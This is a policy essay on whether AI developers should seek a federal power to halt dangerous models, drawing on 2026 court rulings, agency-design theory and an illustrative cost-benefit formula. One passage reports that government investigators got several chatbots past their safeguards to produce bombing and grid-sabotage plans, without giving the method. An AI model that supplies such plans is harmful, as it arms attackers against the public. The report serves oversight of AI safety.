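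On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency and suing them in federal court. An agency that halted AI models would do at least one of these things, so Congress almost certainly cannot protect its leaders from dismissal.

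In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, letting its governors keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, objected that the majority had upset an arrangement dating back to the railroad commission of 1887.

Congress still has weaker tools. It can require Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, a quorum, or a supermajority to approve an order. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would let the other party's two members block an order, but the president can now dismiss them. The remaining three then cannot halt anything if the law still requires four votes, but can act alone if the threshold is based on the number of members in office. The Congressional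 Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

*Slaughter* also makes it riskier to create a halt power and plan to correct it later. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress may need a veto-proof majority, two-thirds of both chambers, to take power back from these agencies, because a president would probably veto any reduction. A developer can no longer rely on the agency's structure for protection, so it has more reason to insist on a judge and an expiry date.

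### The existing powers that a new law leaves alone

A weakness of all these safeguards is that they limit only the power they come with. Judges presume that a new statute leaves older ones in force unless Congress says otherwise or the laws cannot work together. Anthropic's June framework left export controls alone, and the company denied that its October draft was meant to limit them.

Congress could make the new procedure exclusive. The act might provide that no federal official may, under any law, prevent or restrict the release or use of an AI model because of the danger it poses, except through that procedure. The clause would have to cover any measure that has this effect in practice. Otherwise Commerce could evade it by saying, as it could have in June, that it had only required a licence.

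Export controls would need the most careful wording. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any access to the running model. The government has a strong reason to stop a company from sending its weights to a hostile country, and doing so would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. The clause could therefore leave in place controls on transferring weights and on named foreign military users, but it would forbid a blanket licence requirement for using a model over the internet. It would also have to cover the company's foreign employees because, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. Finally, it would have to let courts enforce the limit despite the export law's exemption from ordinary review.

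For procurement, the clause should leave the government free to choose its suppliers. Lin never questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. But the clause would limit any exclusion to the government's own systems and contractors' work on them, so that an agency could not use its contractors to drive a model out of the private market. It would also have to cover both supply-chain laws, since Hegseth used both.

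The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, raises a different problem because it can compel a company to supply something. The president can order businesses to give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. An official might also claim so much of a developer's computing capacity for defence work that it could no longer serve the public. The clause would have to bar officials from using the act to remove a safeguard or keep a model off the market, while still allowing genuine defence orders.

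A government would have good reasons to refuse all this. It cannot foresee every emergency, and the new procedure would be untested. Officials may have secret evidence of a foreign threat that they do not want to show a judge. A clause broad enough to stop evasion might also block legitimate sanctions, and lawyers would argue over whether an order concerned a model's danger or something else, such as a foreign customer. A president would also be reluctant to sign a law removing powers he already had.

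Under one compromise, agencies would keep their existing powers, but any order that took a model away from the American public would lapse after 14 days unless a judge upheld it under the new law's standard. Officials could still act immediately, but they could no longer use a law with weaker safeguards to maintain a halt indefinitely.

### One official, with and without the clause

Suppose Congress has passed a halt law with every safeguard described above, including a 14-day provisional order. A company releases a model, and researchers find a narrow way past its protections. A rival's model has the same weakness. The independent evaluator reports that the risk is low, but the official in charge dislikes the company and wants the model gone.

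Without a clause making the new law's procedure the only one allowed, the official avoids that law, because the evaluator's report and the rival's model would ruin his case under it. Instead, on a Friday evening, he sends the company a letter requiring an export licence for every foreign user. The company cannot tell which users are foreign, so it shuts the model down worldwide. The letter gives no reasons and has no end date, and a judge can barely review it. The company may offer concessions to get its model back. The official can also cite the new law as proof that Congress considers such models dangerous.

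With the clause, the company can ask a court to decide only whether the official used the required procedure, a much simpler question than how dangerous the model was. To win against an export order now, a company must show that officials violated a clear and mandatory limit on their power, and the clause would supply one. The official could try a provisional order instead, which might keep the model offline for up to 14 days, but he would have to explain why the evaluator was wrong and why he had spared the rival. He could also stop his own department from using the model. He could do the company some damage, but he could not keep the model from its other customers.

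Suppose the official is right, and a foreign group is using the bypass to attack hospitals. Without the clause, his letter stops the company from serving the group that night. With the clause, a provisional order does the same, but only if the law provides for one and the attack meets its trigger. Anthropic's October draft didn't provide for provisional orders, so officials would have had to persuade a judge while the attack continued. If the danger were real but slower, even a provisional order might be unavailable, because nobody could show imminent harm. An exclusive-procedure clause makes any defect in the new procedure more dangerous, because officials can't use another law instead.

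## Weighing the benefit of a halt power against the risk of its misuse

In 1989 the American political scientist Terry Moe explained how interest groups design agencies that their opponents may one day run. A group that persuades Congress to create an agency knows it may lose the next election, so it tries to protect the agency in advance. According to the notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, it can write detailed rules into the statute, favour professional staff over political appointees, limit oversight by politicians and give courts a larger role. These devices also restrict the officials the group likes. Moe thought the group would give up some control and accept "structural designs it would never favor on technical grounds alone" in order to protect the agency later.

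Opponents of the agency also help to design it, because the winners usually have to compromise. The opponents ask for rights to appeal, chances to delay and "objective" assessments of each decision, hoping to slow the agency down. A group that wants an agency to survive and a group that wants it to fail may therefore ask for similar things. An AI developer asking for a halt power has both motives, because it wants officials to stop dangerous models, but they may also act against it. That is partly why Anthropic's critics could read its October draft as an attempt to protect the company from the power it had requested.

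### When protection is worth its price

Moe did not explain why some groups protect their agencies much more than others. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) studies this with two mathematical games. In both, groups A and B compete for power over many rounds. A wins each round with probability γ, and B with probability 1 − γ. The winner starts its own programme and decides whether to cancel its opponent's. A group gets a payoff of 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only its opponent's is, and β, a number between 0 and 1, if both are. Each group values each round at δ times the one before.

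Suppose that each group leaves the other's programme alone until the other breaks the truce, and then retaliates for ever. If A keeps the truce, it gets β every round. If A breaks it, it gets 1 now but an average of only γ in later rounds. A therefore keeps the truce only if

β ≥ 1 − δ + δγ

B's condition is the same, with 1 − γ in place of γ. If δ is 0.9 and the groups are evenly matched, both keep the truce when β is at least 0.55. If A wins 90 percent of the time, it keeps the truce only when β is at least 0.91, because B can rarely retaliate. Uncertainty about who will win therefore makes cooperation easier, the opposite of what we would expect from Moe's argument.

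Even if the statute contains no safeguards, an official might leave an AI developer alone because the next administration could retaliate against a company his own party favours. This restraint works only if he cares what happens after he leaves office and the next administration is willing to retaliate. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a developer should not count on either.

In the second game, a group can insulate its programme the first time it wins. Its opponent can then never cancel the programme, but the programme is worth only a fraction α of its full value. If α is 0.6 and we ignore any effect of the opponent's programme, a group that wins one round in five gets an average of 0.2 without insulation and 0.6 with it. A group that wins four rounds in five gets 0.8 without insulation and 0.6 with it. Weak groups therefore have more reason to insulate, and they end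 up with less effective agencies.

De Figueiredo illustrates this with early radio regulation. In the 1920s broadcasters wanted federal control to stop stations from interfering with one another, and they had no organised opponents to fear. Congress gave the Federal Radio Commission wide discretion in 1927 to regulate in the "public interest". By 1934 some broadcasters who had lost their licences were complaining to Congress about their limited rights of appeal, but Congress kept court review narrow when it replaced the commission that year. The Democrats were in a weaker position on tariffs. They had controlled both houses in only five of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and the Republicans kept reversing their tariff cuts. In 1934 the Democrats gave much of Congress's power over tariffs to the president to make their cuts last.

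A safety-focused developer with little influence in Washington looks more like the Democrats than the broadcasters, so it has good reason to accept a slower or narrower halt power in return for protection. But the worst that can happen to a group in these games is losing its programme, whereas a halt power can leave its supporters worse off than if it had never existed. A developer therefore also has to estimate how much harm the power could do.

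Insulating an agency from the president has become harder since the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most agencies. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* describes independence as a bundle of features that includes statutory mandates and appeals to courts as well as protection from dismissal, so Congress can still provide some of it. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a moderate amount of insulation can serve the majority better than complete presidential control. But Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, describe smaller independent agencies as orphans of an overburdened government. They would move these agencies into the executive branch to give them the help of Justice Department lawyers and better coordination with other agencies. A small AI agency might therefore gain independence but lose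 the support it needs to be effective.

### A formula for the request

A developer can estimate whether to campaign for a halt power with a simple formula:

Value = Δ × [(g1 − g0)B − (h1 − h0)H] − R

- Δ is how much its campaign changes the chance that the law passes.
- g is the chance that a needed halt happens, and h is the chance of a wrongful one. For both, 0 means without the law and 1 means with it.
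- B is the benefit of a needed halt, allowing for how likely a dangerous model is to appear.
- H is the harm of a wrongful halt.
- R is the developer's own cost of campaigning, such as angering officials.

The part in square brackets is the value of the law itself. The table shows that value for B = 100 and H = 30, leaving out Δ and R. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities.

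| Case | Needed halt, g0 to g1 | Wrongful halt, h0 to h1 | Gain from needed halts | Loss from wrongful halts | Value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law added to existing powers | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| New law that displaces existing powers | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.15 | 40 | −4.5 | 44.5 |
| Weak officials, existing powers kept | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 5 | 12 | −7 |

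In the first case, the law makes wrongful halts much more likely but is still worth having, because a needed halt matters more than three times as much as a wrongful one. In the second, the new procedure also prevents officials from misusing older laws, so the law slightly reduces the harm from wrongful halts. In the third, officials readily use the power against companies they dislike but seldom recognise a dangerous model.

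### Which estimates decide the sign

The most important estimate is how much the law increases g, the chance of a needed halt. If h rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected loss is 12, so g must rise by more than 0.12 to offset it. Officials would have to stop a dangerous model more than 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the law.

Recent evidence about federal officials is not encouraging. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority would receive reports or impose penalties. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that the government has renamed its AI testing centre twice and that Trump said in China that the United States opposed "anything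 to control" the technology.

Kornbluh also describes more competent government work, in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and needed under 12 hours with each of four leading chatbots to get usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid. Some federal employees can evidently find dangerous behaviour in a model, but it is more doubtful whether the people in charge would act on such findings.

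B depends heavily on how likely a dangerous model is. Someone who thinks such a model is ten times less likely would set B at 10 instead of 100. The first law in the table would then be worth −8, even if that person had the same opinion of the officials. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its free-market critics may therefore be more about the danger of AI than the danger of government.

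H matters less under these assumptions. In the first case, the law would do more harm than good only if H exceeded 100. But H may well be higher than 30. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, responded to the June order by warning against relying on a single source of AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some foreign users, especially if they could run the models themselves. A wrongful halt could therefore leave people using copies that neither American officials nor anyone else can withdraw.

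The June order should also change the estimates of what happens without a new law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government already has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent framework for using it. If g0 is 0.4 and h0 is 0.6, the law in the first case is worth 17 instead of 28. It adds less protection against dangerous models but also less opportunity for misuse.

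Displacing existing powers raises the value in the table from 28 to 44.5, a gain of 16.5. This assumes the new procedure still produces a needed halt 60 percent of the time (g1 = 0.6). If the procedure were so slow or demanding that g1 fell below about 0.44, keeping the existing powers would be better.

Δ and R don't affect whether a law is good, but they do affect whether a good law is worth campaigning for. If the law is worth 28 and a campaign raises its chance of passing by five percentage points, the campaign is worth 1.4 before subtracting R. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, an unnamed Trump administration official called people "politically naive" if they warn that their product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out. If officials react to such warnings by punishing the company, R could easily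 exceed 1.4, assuming it is measured in the same units as harm to the public. A company's lost revenue is usually small compared with a catastrophe, but R also includes any loss of the company's ability to make AI safer.

For some companies, R is negative because campaigning benefits them whatever the law does. Philip Morris wanted to look responsible, and supporting a regulator helped it do so. A company like that may campaign for a law that harms the public, so outsiders should make their own estimates of g and h.

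### What the formula omits

The formula treats all wrongful halts as equally harmful, but wrongly halting the most careful developer's model may also help its less careful rivals. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research firm FAR.AI, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If officials halt a model because its developer reported a flaw, and customers move to a rival that reports nothing, the public may be in more danger than before. If this adds 50 to the harm of each wrongful halt, the value of the law in the first case falls from 28 to 8.

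False assurance does further harm. Suppose people trust a model because the agency has let it through, and that trust makes every disaster officials fail to prevent 10 points worse. The added harm is 4 points if officials miss 40 percent of dangerous models and 7.5 points if they miss 75 percent, so it is greatest when officials are weak. Including it brings the value of the third law in the table to −14.5.

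The formula also assumes that g1 and h1 stay the same, but Congress can enlarge the power later, as it did with railroad rates. A developer should therefore estimate how officials will use the power over the law's whole life. Lambert (2026), who writes about AI models, called the June order "a one-way door" that the country was not ready for. A halt power may also be hard to undo, since presidents have little reason to sign away an authority they hold.

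Finally, averages are misleading when harm is irreversible. A company can often recover from an 18-day shutdown, but nobody can undo a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. This favours a halt power even if officials sometimes misuse it. But some political harm may be irreversible too. A government that decides which AI its opponents can use might be able to stay in office, and then no later legislature would repeal the power.

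### Asking now, despite flawed officials

Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that government should have authority over AI despite its current capabilities. He compared regulation to sport, where a referee cannot belong to either team. A developer has a conflict of interest however honest its employees are, and voters cannot remove its chief executive, while the government at least has a mandate to act for everyone.

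There is also a practical argument for granting the power before officials are competent to use it. Agencies often learn by using their powers, as the Aeronautics Branch did after 1926. Few experts will join an agency that has no power to act, and developers have little reason to show it their best models. If Congress waits for competent officials, it may not get them until after a dangerous model has caused harm.

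With the illustrative numbers, this position holds even if one has a very low opinion of officials' motives. If a wrongful halt were certain under the law (h1 = 1), the law would still be worth 19, provided that g rose to 0.6. Leahy's position therefore depends on B and above all on g1. Officials must be willing to stop a dangerous model, even if they also stop some safe ones.

The June order supports this position only partly. It shows that an American government can take a frontier model offline in a few hours, and Krueger (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, takes it as evidence that governments could stop AI development. But stopping one company over a disputed flaw is much easier than stopping every company when the danger is serious and the models are profitable. An administration might stop one company out of hostility and never try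 to stop them all.

### Sharing authority with a capable agency

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, opposes giving either companies or the government full control. She told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency that can work closely with companies on what they build, how they test it and how they manage the risks. She would combine outside audits with legal liability and make companies responsible for avoiding unreasonable risks. She considers the state laws in New York, California and Illinois a good first step.

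Toner would also stop treating release as the main safety check. Companies want to launch quickly, so they will press officials and evaluators to rush any test required before release. A model can also do harm before release, if employees misuse it or someone steals it. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

Quarterly assessments could increase g because officials would learn about a danger earlier and would not have to judge it days before a launch. They could also reduce H because a mistaken order against an unreleased model would delay the developer's work but would not take away a tool customers relied on.

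Toner's position depends on both g1 and h1, because a capable agency should recognise dangerous models and leave safe ones alone. If g1 were 0.8 and h1 were 0.4, the law would be worth 57, more than any of the laws in the table. But an agency's technical ability protects companies from honest mistakes much better than from malice. Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though the Pentagon had vetted Claude for 18 months. A president can now dismiss an agency's leaders for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and DHS's loss of chemical-security staff shows how quickly expertise can disappear. Toner's plan therefore needs courts or other limits to deal with hostile officials.

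### Refusing to empower a state one distrusts

Civil-liberties groups look first at what governments have done with similar powers. EFF compares restrictions on access to AI models to earlier efforts to restrict encryption, which raised the same free-speech concerns. It considers export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. People use AI models to write, learn and argue, so an official who controls access to those models may gain influence over what people say, a harm that would not appear in a company's accounts.

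Free-market critics worry about what developers will do to avoid punishment. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that unexplained export orders would make companies "slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). The public would lose tools that officials never formally banned. Thierer also worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). A few days before the order, he had published an essay mainly against government ownership of AI companies (R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He argued that political control would replace competition between many firms with officials' choices, and he preferred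 rules that apply generally.

These arguments depend on a high H and a large rise in h. They are most convincing against a vague law that adds a new power and leaves the old ones in place. Gyges relied on a similar estimate when he criticised Anthropic for continuing to ask for government power after its opponents took office.

But a company does not make h zero by refusing to support any new law, because the government keeps its existing powers, and h0 may already be high. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), AI companies know after the Fable shutdown that they need to keep the government happy, although the administration calls its testing scheme voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything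 Biden had proposed. People who distrust the state therefore have a strong reason to support a law that limits its existing powers, even if that law also creates a narrow halt power. EFF leaves room for such a law, since it accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

Other sceptics distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a large company like Facebook could follow new rules more easily than a smaller one. The harm here is lost competition, which counts against a halt power even if officials never halt a safe model. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting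 a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but small firms can struggle in a thriving industry, so his reply does not fully answer the fear about competition.

### Whether the June order set safety back

Some people who work on AI safety thought the June order had made a good outcome less likely. In one hopeful scenario, a careful company gets ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to slow down and study its models before they become dangerous. Anthropic's supporters saw it as that company. Losing its best models could have slowed Anthropic's research while its rivals continued. The order also gave other developers a reason to keep quiet about dangerous abilities.

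Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the administration's volatile approach undermined global safety and governance at a pivotal time. Other governments will be less willing to follow American safety rules if those rules look like a way to hand out favours and punishments.

One reply is that the order made a proper law more likely. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, which opposes Anthropic's approach, calls the order rushed, opaque and legally dubious, but says that companies looking for a more predictable process could end up giving Anthropic the approval system it wanted. The executives' complaints about the crackdown are some evidence for this, though Congress had not passed such a law by December.

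The hopeful view also assumes that a company with a lead would slow down even when doing so became expensive, and that a lead of a few months would be long enough to make a significant difference. Nobody has tested either assumption. If either is wrong, the order did less harm to safety than Anthropic's supporters feared. It lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic later released stronger models.

The loss of candour is probably the more lasting harm, but it is not by itself a reason for a developer to oppose a new law. The government caused this harm with an old power, so a law that made similar orders harder to issue could repair some of the damage.

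### Transparency, liability or audits first

A developer could ask for a milder measure than a halt power, such as a transparency law that makes companies publish their safety plans, test results and serious incidents. Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute considers national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go", although he doubts that American regulation can prevent every disaster when other countries also develop AI. Officials could misuse a transparency law, but they could not use it to take a model offline. The law would also give customers, journalists and legislators evidence they can use without relying on the agency.

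Transparency works if bad publicity makes a developer fix its model or hold it back. It does little to stop a developer that openly admits a risk and releases the model anyway. Kornbluh reports that investors bought shares in Anthropic when it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, even though its prospectus had warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

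Liability makes a company pay for harm that its model causes. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock recommend it to California officials as a good fit for uncertain conditions, because it gives each company a financial reason to find out which precautions work, so regulators do not have to predict this. They argue that insurance can supplement liability but not replace it, and that shielding companies from lawsuits by law would be risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which safeguards work. They also want to protect employees who report risks to public safety, even when the company has broken no rule.

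Liability works only if the threat of paying damages changes a company's behaviour before the harm happens. It should work fairly well for harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace to its model. Like the deterrence Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, it would be weakest against a disaster whose damages the company could not pay. Victims might also struggle to prove that a model had helped an attacker.

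Audits can find dangers that a company missed or preferred not to publish. But if an auditor reports only to the company's board, the auditor can do little when the board ignores the report, which is the weakness of the pledge the executives signed in September. Audits are more useful if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, court or insurer, must read them and can respond.

The formula can compare these measures with a halt power if g means the chance that a dangerous model is stopped by any means. If transparency, liability and audits together raise g from 0.2 to 0.35 and leave h at 0.3, they are worth 15. That is less than the 28 from a halt power under reasonably capable officials, but much better than the −7 under weak ones. A developer that thought the two kinds of officials equally likely would value the halt power at 10.5 and prefer the milder measures.

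A legislature can also adopt the milder measures first and add a halt power later. Officials would learn from published reports and audits what dangerous models look like, which should raise g1 and reduce h1 by the time they received the power. How much the delay matters depends on when the first dangerous model appears. If one appeared within months, Congress could still be years from finishing its evidence-gathering and granting the power.
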